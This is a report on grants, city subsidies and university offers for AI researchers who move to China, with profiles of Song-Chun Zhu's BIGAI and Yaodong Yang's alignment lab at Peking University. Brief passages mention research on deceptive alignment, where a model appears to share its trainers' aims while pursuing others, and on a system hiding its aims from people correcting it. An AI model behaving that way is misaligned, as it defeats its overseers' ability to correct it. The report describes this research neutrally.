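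Category C grants are also fairly easy to spend. Since 2021 NSFC has paid the money as a lump sum, so holders do not need to prepare a detailed budget for approval. However, the evaluators found that some young researchers were so unsure of the rules that they were afraid to spend the money.

The smallest Overseas Fund grant is more than three times as large as a standard category C grant, and the largest is ten times as large. A scientist who works abroad for three years before moving to China can therefore compete for much more money than one who goes home straight after the doctorate.

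Category B is for researchers who have begun to establish themselves. The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission recorded 100 of these awards in the city in 2025, worth 200 million yuan in total, or 2 million each. Category A pays 4 million yuan, or 2.8 million in mathematics and management science, according to HKU, which had five winners in 2025. *National Science Fund for Distinguished Young Scholars*, a Chinese University of Hong Kong guide for applicants that uses the award's former name, describes Category A as NSFC's highest talent scheme.

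The winner of a three-year Overseas Fund grant may have to wait until its last year to apply for category A. Northwest A&F University's *2026年国家自然科学基金项目申请新政策新要求* explains that holders of category B, or of any other national talent award at the same level, cannot apply for category A until the year their current award ends. The Overseas Fund appears to be at that level, since category B used to have the same name without the word "Overseas".

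### Category A before the move

In 2026 NSFC also opened category A to men born in 1991 or later and women born in 1988 or later who had not yet started work in China. Like Overseas Fund applicants, they need a contract or letter of intent from a host. They must start work by the end of November 2026 or lose the grant. NSFC reviews them separately from older applicants and offers them stable, longer-term support.

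The new rule gives the strongest young researchers abroad an alternative to the Overseas Fund. Category A pays at least 4 million yuan in computer science, compared with a maximum of 3 million from the Overseas Fund, and Northwest A&F's summary does not mention a minimum period of work abroad. But the standard is much higher. Under the 2026 rules, a person can also apply for only one national talent award a year, so someone who applied for category A in March and failed could not try the Overseas Fund that June.

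Most people who have just finished a doctorate would be better off with the Overseas Fund, if they qualify, or with category C. The category A route is more realistic for someone in their early thirties who already leads a group or has produced widely used work. The category A route is too new for anyone to know whether it will bring AI researchers home, and NSFC has not said how many of the 2026 winners were still abroad when they applied.

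### Up to 28 million yuan over 15 years

A few category A holders can stay on NSFC funding for 15 years. Peng describes the system, which started in 2024, in *China's top young scientists rewarded with exponential growth in research grants*. The first grant is 4 million yuan over five years. When it ends, NSFC rates the holders, and the top 20% can receive another 8 million yuan over the next five years. Half of that group then get 16 million yuan for a final five years, which brings the total to 28 million.

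Of 100 people who win the first grant, about 20 receive the second and 10 the third. Those 10 are the top tenth of a group that has already won the country's most selective youth award, although Peng describes them as the top tenth of China's young scientists. Very few returnees will receive the third grant. The system was still running in 2026, when NSFC's notice to applicants listed continuation grants under category A.

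Fifteen years of funding would let a professor pursue one research agenda without constantly looking for the next grant, but the ratings between grants add to the pressure to stay on the same subject.

Some scientists fear that the larger grants will widen the gap between the best-funded researchers and everyone else. NSFC acknowledges that its talent grants already go mainly to a few regions and institutions. Category C awards are the most widely spread of the three categories, yet researchers in Beijing, Jiangsu, Guangdong, Shanghai and Zhejiang won 49% of them in 2025. A returnee who joins a leading university in one of these places will have more colleagues who know how to win such grants, but will also face more competition from them.

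### Private prizes

Young professors can also compete for private awards. One of the best known is the Science Exploration Award, a charitable prize founded in 2018. Scientists rather than officials choose the winners. The award had supported 347 people by August 2025, when 50 new winners from 33 institutions were announced (施, 2025, *50位青年科学家获2025年“科学探索奖”*). AI researchers could fit under its information and electronics or interdisciplinary research categories.

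The prize mostly goes to people further along in their careers than a new assistant professor. Only six of the 50 winners in 2025 were born in the 1990s, although the organisers reserved one "new star" place in each field for a younger scientist. 施 does not state the prize amount or the winners' research topics, so the report is not evidence that the award has supported work on AI safety.

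## What cities and universities add to an offer

An Overseas Fund award is worth 1 to 3 million yuan wherever the winner works. The salary, the flat and the number of doctoral students depend on the university, and the city may add a grant or a tax refund. A researcher choosing between two Chinese universities mostly compares these local terms, and universities publish only some of them.

### Four offers from 2026

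The four offers compared here come from institutions that recruit in AI or computer security. SRIAS's *Join us! Apply for the NSFC Excellent Young Scientists Fund (Overseas)* (2026) is an invitation from Tongji University's institute for autonomous systems in Shanghai, which works on robots, drones and self-driving vehicles. Tianjin University (2026) is recruiting for its School of Cybersecurity. Tsinghua SIGS, Tsinghua's graduate school in Shenzhen, lists AI first among its information technology fields in its 2026 call for Overseas Fund applicants. Communication University of China, a media university in Beijing, is recruiting computer scientists and cybersecurity researchers, among others.

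| | Post | Salary | Research money | Students and staff | Housing | If the national award fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRIAS | Tenure-track professor | No figure; bonuses on top | 2 to 6 million yuan, half of it national | Graduate places every year, number not given | Temporary flat, help with city schemes | Not stated |
| Tianjin University | Senior post with the right to supervise doctoral students | No figure; settlement allowance on top | No figure | Separate quota of graduate places during the first contract; two postdocs | Temporary housing | Priority for another post on the state payroll |
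| Tsinghua SIGS | Assistant, associate or full professor | No figure; relocation allowance on top | No figure | Up to three doctoral places a year; part of postdocs' pay | Not stated | Not stated, but faculty posts are also open to direct applicants |
| Communication University of China | "Young professor" on the state payroll | No figure | Depends on field and need | Help with building a team, no numbers | Temporary housing | Possible priority for another young-talent post |

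Tongji's is the only one of the four institutes that states an amount for research funding. That amount is what a winner of the national grant receives, and it combines the grant with an equal sum from the university. An offer from Shanghai Jiao Tong University's low-carbon college also matches the national grant at least one to one.

Tsinghua SIGS appears to offer the most student places, but the English and Chinese versions of its text differ. The English version says the school will finance up to three doctoral students a year, which would make up to nine in three years, compared with the four that Dalian University of Technology offers. The Chinese version says each professor can have up to three places, but the number for mainland students depends on that year's state enrolment plan. It mentions scholarships only for international students. A candidate who reads only the English version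 could get fewer students than expected and might have to pay them from a grant.

Tianjin comes closest to advertising for AI safety. Its research fields include "artificial intelligence security", which is ambiguous because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. The term probably refers mainly to attacks on AI systems and leaks of their data, since the school specializes in cybersecurity. Someone who works on robustness or misuse would fit in more easily there than someone who works on alignment. The school also requires candidates for its regular posts to support the leadership of the Communist Party.

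None of the four gives a salary. One reason may be the Education Ministry's 2020 ban on advertising a price for each talent title. Another is that strong candidates negotiate their own terms. A 2023 Fudan University (复旦大学) notice for young researchers in data science and brain-inspired AI was unusually specific. It appears to offer 500,000 yuan a year before tax, including social insurance, plus at least 50,000 yuan a year in performance pay for the first three years. A job site's copy of the notice omits the unit, but tens of thousands of yuan is the only plausible reading.

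Universities say more about family life. SRIAS promises quick registration as a Shanghai resident, which makes it easier to use the city's schools and other public services, and Dalian offers priority security screening at airports and railway stations in its province. Housing can be worth far more than either. Hainan University (2025), in China's southern island province, pays 5,000 yuan a month towards rent for the first three years, or 180,000 yuan in total. Its recruits can also apply for a provincial flat of up to 150 square metres if the province recognises them as talent of a certain grade. They own the flat outright after working in Hainan for eight years.

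The eight-year rule encourages people to stay well beyond the three years the Overseas Fund requires, because someone who leaves after six years has had the use of a flat but does not own it.

### Shanghai's grant for the laboratory

Shanghai's Pujiang program supports people who studied abroad and have come to the city to do research or start a company. Under the Shanghai Talent Work Bureau's *关于发布2026年度上海市白玉兰人才计划浦江项目申请指南的通知* (2026), a scientist at a university receives 300,000 yuan (about $43,000) for a project that runs from December 2026 to November 2028. A social scientist receives half as much.

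The city pays the money into the employer's account, and the researcher can spend it only on the project. A recipient who changes jobs or moves abroad before finishing must settle the accounts, and the unspent balance goes back to the city. The city takes back the grant in cases of fraud or serious misconduct.

Applicants must have been born in 1981 or later, so they can be about five years older than the Overseas Fund allows. They must work in Shanghai full-time for at least nine months a year. Researchers can apply if they entered China in January 2023 or later, or if they are still abroad and have a firm agreement with a Shanghai employer.

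Shanghai does not let applicants submit a topic that already has public funding. For example, a new professor who wins an Overseas Fund award to study how to detect deception by language models could not use the same project to obtain the Pujiang money, and would have to propose something else, perhaps on robustness. The rule stops the state from paying twice for the same work, but a professor with two or three students may have to run two projects at once.

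A special track for urgent needs covers AI, but it pays an individual the same 300,000 yuan. Its advantage is that postdocs can apply if their employer or its supervising body recommends them. The track also gives 500,000 yuan to a team of at least three people, or at most 167,000 yuan each, so three researchers who could win individual grants would get more by applying separately.

Some local awards go to almost everyone a university nominates. Shanghai Jiao Tong's low-carbon college, which has 26 full-time faculty members, says all 22 of its nominees for a Shanghai program for high-level overseas talent have succeeded. The city award is therefore in practice part of the college's offer to recruits. Other departments may do less well, and an AI department in a large university probably has more candidates competing for each nomination.

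### Shenzhen's tax refund

Shenzhen gives money to the researcher personally, through an income tax refund. Under the city finance bureau's (深圳市财政局) guide, *深圳市粤港澳大湾区个人所得税优惠政策2024纳税年度财政补贴申报指南* (2025), people whom the city recognises as overseas talent, either "high-end" or in short supply, can claim back any income tax they paid in Shenzhen above 15% of taxable income. The refund is itself tax-free. The city issued a new guide in January 2026.

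The refund is small for an ordinary academic salary. At China's standard rates, a person with 500,000 yuan of taxable income owes 97,080 yuan in tax. Fifteen percent of that income is 75,000 yuan, so the refund is 22,080 yuan. With 1 million yuan of taxable income, the tax is 268,080 yuan and the refund is 118,080 yuan. There is no refund below about 319,000 yuan, because the average tax rate is already under 15%.

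Shenzhen's tax refund therefore matters most to people with company-level pay or a second salary. It may help the city attract an engineer from a commercial AI laboratory, but it does little for an assistant professor. Because the refund covers tax on work already done, the city also has little reason to reclaim it when someone leaves.

Other Shenzhen schemes have their own age limits. The city's 2022 rules on living subsidies for new doctoral recruits include returnees, but only those aged 35 or under when hired. A 37-year-old could qualify for the Overseas Fund but be too old for the city's subsidy.

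Shenzhen has also considered research grants almost as large as the national ones. An undated draft that the city published for comment proposes up to 500,000 yuan for postdocs and people within three years of the doctorate, up to 2 million for researchers under 38, and up to 3 million for those under 45. The city would make at most 100, 30 and 20 of these awards a year, respectively. The draft does not establish what the city pays now.

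### Wuhan pays people who are still negotiating

In March 2026, Wuhan's high-tech zone, Optics Valley, began paying overseas researchers before they had accepted a job. According to *OVC launches global talent recruitment initiative* (2026), a researcher with a doctorate who is in talks with an employer in the zone can receive 15,000 yuan a month, or 40,000 yuan with more than two family members. Senior engineers from foreign companies receive 25,000 or 60,000 yuan.

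The zone also pays 100,000 yuan to researchers with doctorates who take a full-time job there, but it excludes people hired by public institutions, which include most Chinese universities. A new professor would therefore probably not qualify, though a researcher who joined an AI company in the zone could. Recruitment agencies also receive 100,000 yuan for introducing a chief scientist or similar person.

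Such local schemes make companies more attractive relative to universities. They may bring AI researchers back to China without adding anyone to its academic safety groups.

### The reported Beijing program

Strider reported a "New Thousand Talents Program" in Beijing but cites no government document for it, and the program remains unconfirmed. The name would be surprising, since the original plan attracted foreign investigations.

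Beijing has publicly announced a more modest offer. *When Youth is in Its Prime* (2026), a notice on a city website, describes a campaign launched in May to attract overseas students. The campaign offers winners of an entrepreneurship competition up to 2 million yuan and help finding investors. That money is for people starting companies, so it would be of little use to a professor who wants to run a university laboratory.

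Strider also reports subsidies of more than $700,000 for returnees in Shenzhen and living allowances of nearly $300,000 in some Shanghai districts. These figures need checking too. Such sums may be available to senior people, but they are many times larger than the Pujiang grant, and a new assistant professor should not expect them.

### A three-year budget for a small safety group

SRIAS's offer is detailed enough to estimate what a new professor could afford. Suppose the professor wins an Overseas Fund award, receives an equal sum from the university, and hires three doctoral students and one engineer. The university pays the professor's own salary.

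The costs in the table are assumed round figures, because the offer gives no pay rates. Each student costs 60,000 yuan a year and the engineer 400,000, including insurance. Travel, data and small equipment take another 100,000 a year. The rest goes on renting GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, at an assumed 10 yuan (about $1.45) an hour for an older data-centre chip such as Nvidia's A100.

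| Million yuan over three years | Smallest award | Middle award | Largest award |
|---|---|---|---|
| National grant | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| University match | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Three doctoral students | −0.54 | −0.54 | −0.54 |
| One engineer | −1.20 | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| Travel, data, small equipment | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Left for GPU time | −0.04 | 1.96 | 3.96 |
| GPU-hours at 10 yuan | none | 196,000 | 396,000 |

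With the smallest award, the group would run out of money before renting a single GPU. A Pujiang grant would leave it with 260,000 yuan, enough to rent one GPU day and night for three years at 10 yuan an hour. The middle award would pay for seven or eight GPUs over the same period, and the largest for about 15. At 20 yuan an hour, the group could rent half as many.

The engineer is the largest cost. Without one, the group with the middle award would have about 316,000 GPU-hours instead of 196,000, but the students would have to maintain the software and the experiments. Going without is easier for a professor whose institute already employs engineers.

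A common rule of thumb is enough to estimate which experiments fit this budget. Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. An A100 that sustains 150 trillion operations a second, about half its peak speed, performs 5.4 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour.

Much alignment research consists of training a finished model a little further. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of new examples takes 6 × 7 billion × 100 million operations, or 4.2 × 10¹⁸, which is about eight GPU-hours and costs 80 yuan. Reinforcement learning costs more because the model must produce many answers to be scored, but even with 100 times as much computing, a run would cost about 8,000 yuan. The middle budget could pay for more than 200 such runs, enough for the group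 to test many variations of a method and repeat the important ones.

Training the same 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens would take about 156,000 GPU-hours, or 1.6 million yuan. The group with the middle award could do this once and would have little left for anything else. But a single model is rarely enough. Testing whether removing dangerous material from the training text makes a model safer, for example, requires at least two models, one trained with the material and one without. That would cost 3.1 million yuan, which only the group with the largest award could afford. The others would have to use much smaller models and hope that the result also holds for large ones.

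Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take nearly 12 million GPU-hours and cost about 117 million yuan, far more than any combination of the awards described here. Even running a very large open model is awkward for a small group. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, needs 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece just to store its parameters. The group would have to rent many GPUs for short periods instead of keeping a few running.

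The package therefore suits returnees who want to continue modifying, attacking or testing existing models of moderate size in China. Someone whose work at a foreign company depended on training large models would need a partner with its own cluster, or would have to change their research agenda. If they published on different questions after the move, the reason could be money as easily as a change of interest.

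Access to shared computers could matter more than any of the cash. SRIAS lists a large GPU computing centre among its facilities, but its offer does not specify how many hours a new professor receives or at what price. A second post at an institute such as Shanghai Qi Zhi may also provide computing time.

### Money that depends on winning

Returnees' most common worries about these offers are late payments, pressure to publish before a review, and research money that depends on a national award. The universities' own terms confirm the dependence on an award. Southern University of Science and Technology (SUSTech, 2026), a public university in Shenzhen, says its research funding depends on government policy and the outcome of the application, with exceptions for special cases. SRIAS's match also depends on an award, since there is nothing to match if NSFC turns the applicant down.

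The risk of failure is substantial even at successful universities. SUSTech reports that 38.67% of its candidates won in the first Overseas Fund round of 2025, its best result so far. SRIAS claims a success rate of over 60%. These figures don't measure the national success rate, since universities choose whom to nominate and have a reason to advertise good results, but they can help candidates judge roughly how much to discount an offer. A package of 4 million yuan that depends entirely on the award has an expected value of 2.4 million at a 60% chance of winning, and about 1.5 million at SUSTech's rate.

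Several universities make offers to candidates who reach NSFC's final review but are not selected. Hainan can hire them on the terms for its third level of talent and gives them priority for provincial programs. Tianjin and Communication University of China give them priority for other posts. Priority does not guarantee a job, and these offers do not cover people whom NSFC rejects at an earlier stage.

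The universities have a reasonable case for these terms. A match lets a university spend more on people whose work outside experts have also judged good, instead of committing millions of yuan based only on a CV and an interview. A university that guaranteed every recruit the full sum would have to hire fewer people or offer each less.

The risk falls mainly on candidates who move early. Someone who stays abroad until NSFC announces the result can turn down a poor offer and keep their job, while someone who has already resigned and moved a family to Tianjin has much less bargaining power. An early mover is safest with a contract that states how much research money the university will pay without the award. No such figure is published for any of the offers compared here.

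### Late payment

There seems to be little public evidence about how often universities pay late. City money is easier to trace because auditors examine it. *深圳市2014-2016年度人才类专项资金使用绩效审计调查结果公告*, a report by Shenzhen's audit bureau, found that the city budgeted 7.467 billion yuan for attracting talent from 2014 to 2016 and spent 5.475 billion, or 73%.

Judging by the yearly figures, this shortfall of over a quarter seems to be mostly unused reserves rather than promised money that never arrived. About 85% of it came from two pots in the 2016 budget, which were mostly a reserve for talent policies. The city had set aside 2.2 billion yuan in them and used only 515 million. It slightly overspent its regular talent budget in 2015 and 2016. Regular spending fell well short only in 2014, at 937 million yuan out of 1.426 billion. It is unclear from the totals whether recipients waited for their money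 that year or fewer people qualified than the city had expected.

Some delays are built into the programs. Shenzhen issued its guide to refunds for the 2024 tax year at the end of May 2025, so a researcher who overpaid tax in January 2024 had to wait at least 16 months to claim a refund. In Shanghai, a scientist who arrived in January 2023 can still apply for a Pujiang grant in 2026, for a project that begins almost four years after the move. Money that arrives this late cannot help set up a laboratory.

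### Publishing before the review

The complaint about early reviews is better supported by evidence. A university that reviews a new professor after three years is judging the period when output is usually lowest, as Ash and colleagues found for Young Thousand Talents winners.

Student recruitment adds to the problem. A professor who starts in January 2027 will probably receive the first doctoral students that September. Those students will have been in the laboratory for a little over two years when a three-year review comes at the end of 2029. The professor's early papers will depend heavily on postdocs, the engineer and work brought from abroad. AI researchers have some advantage over chemists because they can run experiments without building a physical laboratory and publish at conferences within months.

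Some universities try to shorten the slow start. Tianjin promises graduate places in the first year of employment and supports two postdocs, who can begin producing papers sooner than new students. Recruits can also choose between joining an existing team and setting up their own. Experienced colleagues and shared equipment should make early papers easier to produce in an existing team, but a returnee who wanted to start an alignment agenda may be drawn into the team's research questions and spend the first contract on those instead.

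SUSTech defends its version of the tenure track by saying that international reviewers and an academic committee assess the staff, who can build independent groups and choose their own research. Outside review protects a newcomer from being judged only by senior local colleagues, but it works less well for a researcher in a small field such as alignment if the reviewers come from other parts of AI and rely on the number of papers.

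## Song-Chun Zhu and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence

Song-Chun Zhu, a specialist in computer vision, left the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in September 2020 to run the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), a new state-backed institute. He was in his early fifties, more than ten years over the age limit the Overseas Fund later set, and had been a full professor since 2006. BIGAI offered him far more than any startup package could. It aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that equals or exceeds people at most mental tasks.

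### From Los Angeles to Beijing

Zhu earned his first degree at the University of Science and Technology of China in 1991 and his doctorate at Harvard in 1996, according to Peking University's *Song-Chun Zhu*. After short periods at Stanford and Ohio State, he moved to UCLA in 2002. In 2003, he and other researchers won the Marr Prize, the highest honour in computer vision, for work on breaking images down into visual patterns, according to the South China Morning Post's *Artificial intelligence expert Zhu Songchun to return to China from US*.

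In 2020 Peking University made Song-Chun Zhu a chair professor and director of its Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The university was also working with the Beijing city government, the central government and other universities to set up the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which Zhu has directed from the start. BIGAI's other main partner is Tsinghua University. The Washington Times (2024), citing Zhu's website, reported that he leads an AI institute attached to two Beijing universities. By January 2025 he was also dean of Peking University's School of Intelligence Science and a member of a national political advisory body, according to *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2025), translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

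Other senior computer scientists have made similar moves. *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2024) mentions Harry Shum, who left Microsoft in February 2020 and joined Tsinghua a month later. It lists the inducements such people may receive, including joint appointments, an institute directorship and sometimes access to China's leaders.

### An institute instead of a startup package

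BIGAI is a non-profit institute supported by the Beijing city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology, according to Peking University's *Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* (2023). CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* describes premises with room for 1,000 staff, though far fewer people may work there.

BIGAI had recruited about 30 leading scientists from US and UK universities by May 2023, many of them from Zhu's team at UCLA. In January 2024 it was advertising another 25 jobs on its English website.

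BIGAI's budget, Zhu's salary and any contract setting out his power to hire do not appear to be public. But he founded and directs the institute, and the arrival of so many former colleagues suggests that he had a large say in appointments.

Dalian offers Overseas Fund candidates a team of 13, which is generous for a junior professor, but they must first win the national award. BIGAI can make its own offers. According to BIGAI's *Transforming AI Together*, qualified researchers can lead their own teams and teach students from TongClass, a program for promising students. The institute promises market-rate salaries and housing for eligible staff.

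Zhu's position carries political expectations that a junior award does not. The Overseas Fund lets winners choose their own topics, while BIGAI's stated principles include "serving national strategies". Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, calls the institute a flagship of China's state-backed pursuit of AGI. These expectations may restrict Zhu very little, because the institute's research program is largely his own.

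### Small data, big tasks

Most leading AI companies build large language models, which learn by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. According to CSET, Zhu considers this approach misguided and too expensive. BIGAI calls its alternative "small data, big tasks" and, in *About Us*, traces the idea to cognitive science and developmental psychology. A child who has seen a few cups can recognise a new one, drink from it and guess that someone reaching for it is thirsty. BIGAI wants agents that learn this kind of common sense from limited experience and use it for many tasks.

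An agent of this kind needs a representation of what matters, called a value function, which gives each possible outcome a score. For a cleaning robot the score might be

*V = w₁ × speed + w₂ × quiet + w₃ × care with fragile objects*

where the weights *w* show how much each goal counts. Engineers can read the weights and change them. A language model may also behave as if it cares about quiet, but the preference is spread across billions of parameters and nobody can simply look it up.

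The agent also needs a model of other minds, which estimates what another person knows, wants and is likely to do. Suppose the owner closes the bedroom door while the robot is vacuuming. A robot that models only the room registers an obstacle, while one that also models the owner may infer that someone is asleep and give more weight to being quiet.

BIGAI's stated goal also includes values. China Daily's *Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes the goal as an agent that acts independently and is consistent with human emotions, ethics and moral concepts, but does not specify whose ethics. Johnson argues that success in AGI would let the Party-state shape how such systems are aligned. In *AI gets a mind of its own*, a feature article that BIGAI sponsored, Zhu calls Chinese thinking about the mind essential for guiding AGI to benefit humanity.

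In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had a success with a chatbot that runs on a large language model and seemed to rival American chatbots at a fraction of the computing cost. The same article presents this as welcome news for Zhu because of the low cost, but that low cost is evidence against his claim that such models are economically infeasible, and it does not show that his own approach works.

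### Robots that learn what a person values

Zhu was the last author of *In Situ Bidirectional Human-Robot Value Alignment*, which Yuan and colleagues published in *Science Robotics* in 2022. In their experiment, people worked with robots that had to learn the correct value function for a task. Each person watched what the robots did, judged what the robots were prioritizing, and corrected them. The learning was "bidirectional" because the robots were estimating the correct values while the person was estimating which values the robots had learned.

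An invented example shows how a robot can learn from corrections. Suppose a robot is searching a building and thinks it equally likely that its user mainly wants speed or mainly wants a thorough search. It begins slowly. A user who wants speed would object 80% of the time, and one who wants thoroughness 20% of the time. The user objects. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the user wants speed rises from 50% to

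*0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%*

If the robot is still slow and the user objects again, the probability rises to about 94%.

The user also has to track the robot's progress. A user who wrongly thinks the robot has understood will stop correcting it too soon, while one who doesn't notice that it has understood will waste time on more corrections, which the robot may interpret as a demand for even more speed.

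Yuan and colleagues measured how close the robots' value function came to the true one and how accurately people estimated the robots' values. They found evidence that both the robots and the people learned, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), a later study of trust between people and robots.

This is alignment research, because the robots are learning to pursue what their user intends. It also fits an established definition from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) defined value alignment as a game where a person and a robot both score points according to the person's goals, but the robot does not know those goals at first. They proved that the person can do better by acting in a way that teaches the robot, even if this takes longer, than by acting as they would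 alone.

The experiment is easier than alignment outside the laboratory because it has a correct answer to measure the robots against. In *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), there is no such answer, because the person and the robot each have their own goals and neither set is the true one. Real users may also be unsure what they want, or disagree with one another. A value function with a handful of goals cannot account for anything its designers left out, such as privacy in the case of a cleaning robot.

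The experiment covers only a small part of AI safety. It does not test whether a system would hide its aims from a person who wanted to correct it, or help someone do harm. Most of BIGAI's work is meant to make AI more capable, so counting all of its researchers as working on safety would be a mistake. CSET also notes that the pursuit of AGI itself raises safety concerns.

### What Zhu brought from UCLA

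According to CSET, Zhu's beliefs about why and how to build AGI came from his computer vision work at UCLA. His general research agenda therefore predates his return to China, and BIGAI gave him the means to pursue it on a much larger scale.

His interest in value alignment is harder to date. The *Science Robotics* paper came out less than two years after he left Los Angeles, and research with human participants takes time to design, run and publish. Many members of his UCLA team followed him to BIGAI, and others at UCLA continued to write papers with its researchers. The work probably began in California or grew directly out of research there, but this cannot be confirmed from the publication date alone. The basic idea already existed, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley had published their definition in 2016.

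Zhu's alignment work, on inferring human values, is also only one part of the plan to build general intelligence that he brought home. He did not move to Beijing to set up a safety group. Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, by contrast, concentrates on alignment.

### What US lawmakers asked

In November 2023, Newsweek's *How the U.S. Funded China's AI Ambitions* (Tatlow, 2023) reported that the US government had given at least $30 million in grants for research led by Zhu. On 17 January 2024, five Republican chairs of House committees and subcommittees opened an inquiry and sent letters to UCLA, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Defense Department (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2024).

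The lawmakers wanted information about Zhu's research and grants, and about the rules on conflicts of interest. McKenzie (2024) reported in *Republicans Launch Research Security Probe into Former UCLA Scientist* that they also sought details of any researcher with UCLA ties, or with funding from NSF or the Defense Department, who lived in China or had links to the Communist Party. A scientist could fall into that group just by taking a job in China.

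NSF and the Defense Department have both acknowledged funding Zhu's work, but the $30 million total for research he led over his career is Newsweek's figure. Such money goes to the university to pay for students, staff and equipment, so it was not Zhu's personal income.

The lawmakers singled out $1.2 million, about 4% of the total, that the Office of Naval Research awarded in 2021, after Zhu had left. The committee described the recipient as a project "once led by" Zhu, which does not mean that he controlled or received the money in Beijing. The Defense Department told Newsweek that many researchers were involved in the grants.

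The claims about his Chinese ties are less well documented. The lawmakers wrote that Zhu joined the Thousand Talents Plan in 2010. McKenzie repeats the date as fact, but the plan's organisers never published a full list of its senior members, and no official page, including Zhu's at Peking University, is known to confirm the claim. In its statement, the committee also quoted Newsweek's claims that Zhu had set up a parallel institute near Wuhan and taken a post at a Beijing university that mainly supports military research, but it named neither institution.

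According to the letters, Zhu also compared the military importance of the AI race to that of the race for the atomic bomb. CSET reports a similar comparison to China's "two bombs, one satellite" programs, which produced the country's first nuclear weapons and satellite, but says he was comparing their strategic importance, which is broader than military use. CSET and Newsweek are not entirely independent sources, since Hannas, who co-wrote CSET's study of BIGAI, had edited a book with Tatlow on China's pursuit of foreign technology.

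None of this establishes that Zhu broke the law. In its statement, the committee does not accuse him of a crime or of hiding a Chinese post, and its inquiry appears to have produced no public finding. The ban on federal agencies funding members of "malign" talent programs took effect only in August 2024, long after he had left.

UCLA did not respond when The Washington Times asked about the investigation, the Defense Department declined to answer the newspaper's questions, and the article includes no comment from Zhu. NSF had told Newsweek that it learned of risks from Zhu's foreign affiliations "near the end range" of his funding. NSF's head of research security told The Washington Times that the agency can now identify undisclosed talent program memberships, but she did not say whether Zhu had failed to disclose one.

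The inquiry cannot have caused Zhu's move, because it began more than three years later. The China Initiative was already under way when he left, but the timing alone does not show that it influenced him. The job itself was reason enough to go, because few universities could have offered him an institute of that size.

Hannas and colleagues question whether such departures hurt the United States as much as lawmakers assume. They argue that China also benefits from scientists who stay abroad and work with Chinese colleagues, and that the strongest scientists are less likely to return. Their evidence on the second point comes largely from Young Thousand Talents, whose winners were much earlier in their careers than Zhu, so it is of little use for judging the effect of losing a senior professor whose former team went with him.

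## Yaodong Yang and the alignment group at Peking University

Yaodong Yang is an assistant professor at the Peking University institute that Zhu directs. He leads the PKU Alignment and Interaction Research Lab (PAIR Lab). In 2023 the lab published Safe RLHF, a method for making a chatbot as helpful as possible while keeping harmful answers under a limit. Yang trained in Britain and worked there on reinforcement learning and game theory. His alignment papers seem to have started only after he arrived in Beijing.

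### From London to Beijing

Like Zhu, Yang earned his first degree at the University of Science and Technology of China. According to his Peking University faculty page, *Yaodong Yang*, he then earned a master's at Imperial College London and a doctorate at University College London, which chose his dissertation as its only nominee for an international prize. He was an assistant professor at King's College London before returning to China. The Berggruen Institute's profile of him as a 2024–2025 fellow, also titled *Yaodong Yang*, lists two industry jobs as well, as a principal researcher at Huawei's British operation and a senior manager at the insurer AIG.

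Neither profile dates these posts or the move. The faculty page probably dates from 2022 or early 2023, because its latest award is from 2022 and it lists just over 70 conference papers. By December 2023 he had more than 100, according to SCAI's *Yaodong YANG* (2023), a profile for a conference in Singapore. He was in Beijing by July 2023, when he gave a Peking University address on a paper. The faculty page also lists a visiting post at King's, so he kept a British connection for a time.

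The Singapore and Berggruen profiles call him a Boya assistant professor. Boya is the name of a pagoda on the Peking University campus, and the title appears to be the university's own, not a national award. It may bring extra pay or research money, but neither profile explains what comes with it, and the faculty page doesn't mention the title.

Yang's profiles mention no post at an American university and no American grant, so his return is poor evidence about the effects of US scrutiny. It is more useful for studying whether returnees bring alignment research with them.

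### His subjects before and after

The faculty page lists Yang's research areas as reinforcement learning, game theory and multi-agent systems, in which several programs learn to cooperate or compete. It does not mention alignment. His prizes from 2020 and 2021 came from conferences on robot learning and multi-agent systems.

The description of Yang's research had changed by the end of 2023. SCAI lists AI alignment among his fields and says his laboratory works on decision making, strategic interaction and value alignment for AGI. The later Berggruen Institute profile lists safe interaction between people and AI first, together with value alignment.

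Yang took up alignment while continuing to work on his earlier subjects. His entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Yaodong Yang 0001*, lists 28 conference papers for 2025. Thirteen mention alignment or human feedback in their titles, while others deal with robot hands, carbon trading and models of the economy. None of his seven journal articles from that year has alignment in its title, and four concern multi-agent learning or games. Some of those articles may report older work, and titles are only a rough guide to content. Even so, he still runs a broad research group in which alignment is the largest subject.

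The group's alignment work now covers more than harmful answers. Its 2025 preprints include one on deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its trainers' aims while pursuing others, and one on the safety of robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. Yang, Zhu and 27 co-authors wrote a survey of the whole field, which *ACM Computing Surveys* published in 2026.

### BeaverTails

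The group was publishing on alignment by May 2023, when Yang and colleagues posted *Heterogeneous Value Alignment Evaluation for Large Language Models*, a paper on how to evaluate the models' values. dblp lists a 2025 conference version. In July 2023, Ji, Liu and colleagues released *BeaverTails*, a collection of questions and answers for training safer chatbots. They took provocative questions, such as how to steal from a shop without getting caught, mostly from a set published by the American company Anthropic. They then used Alpaca-7B, a small open chatbot with little safety training, to generate several answers to each.

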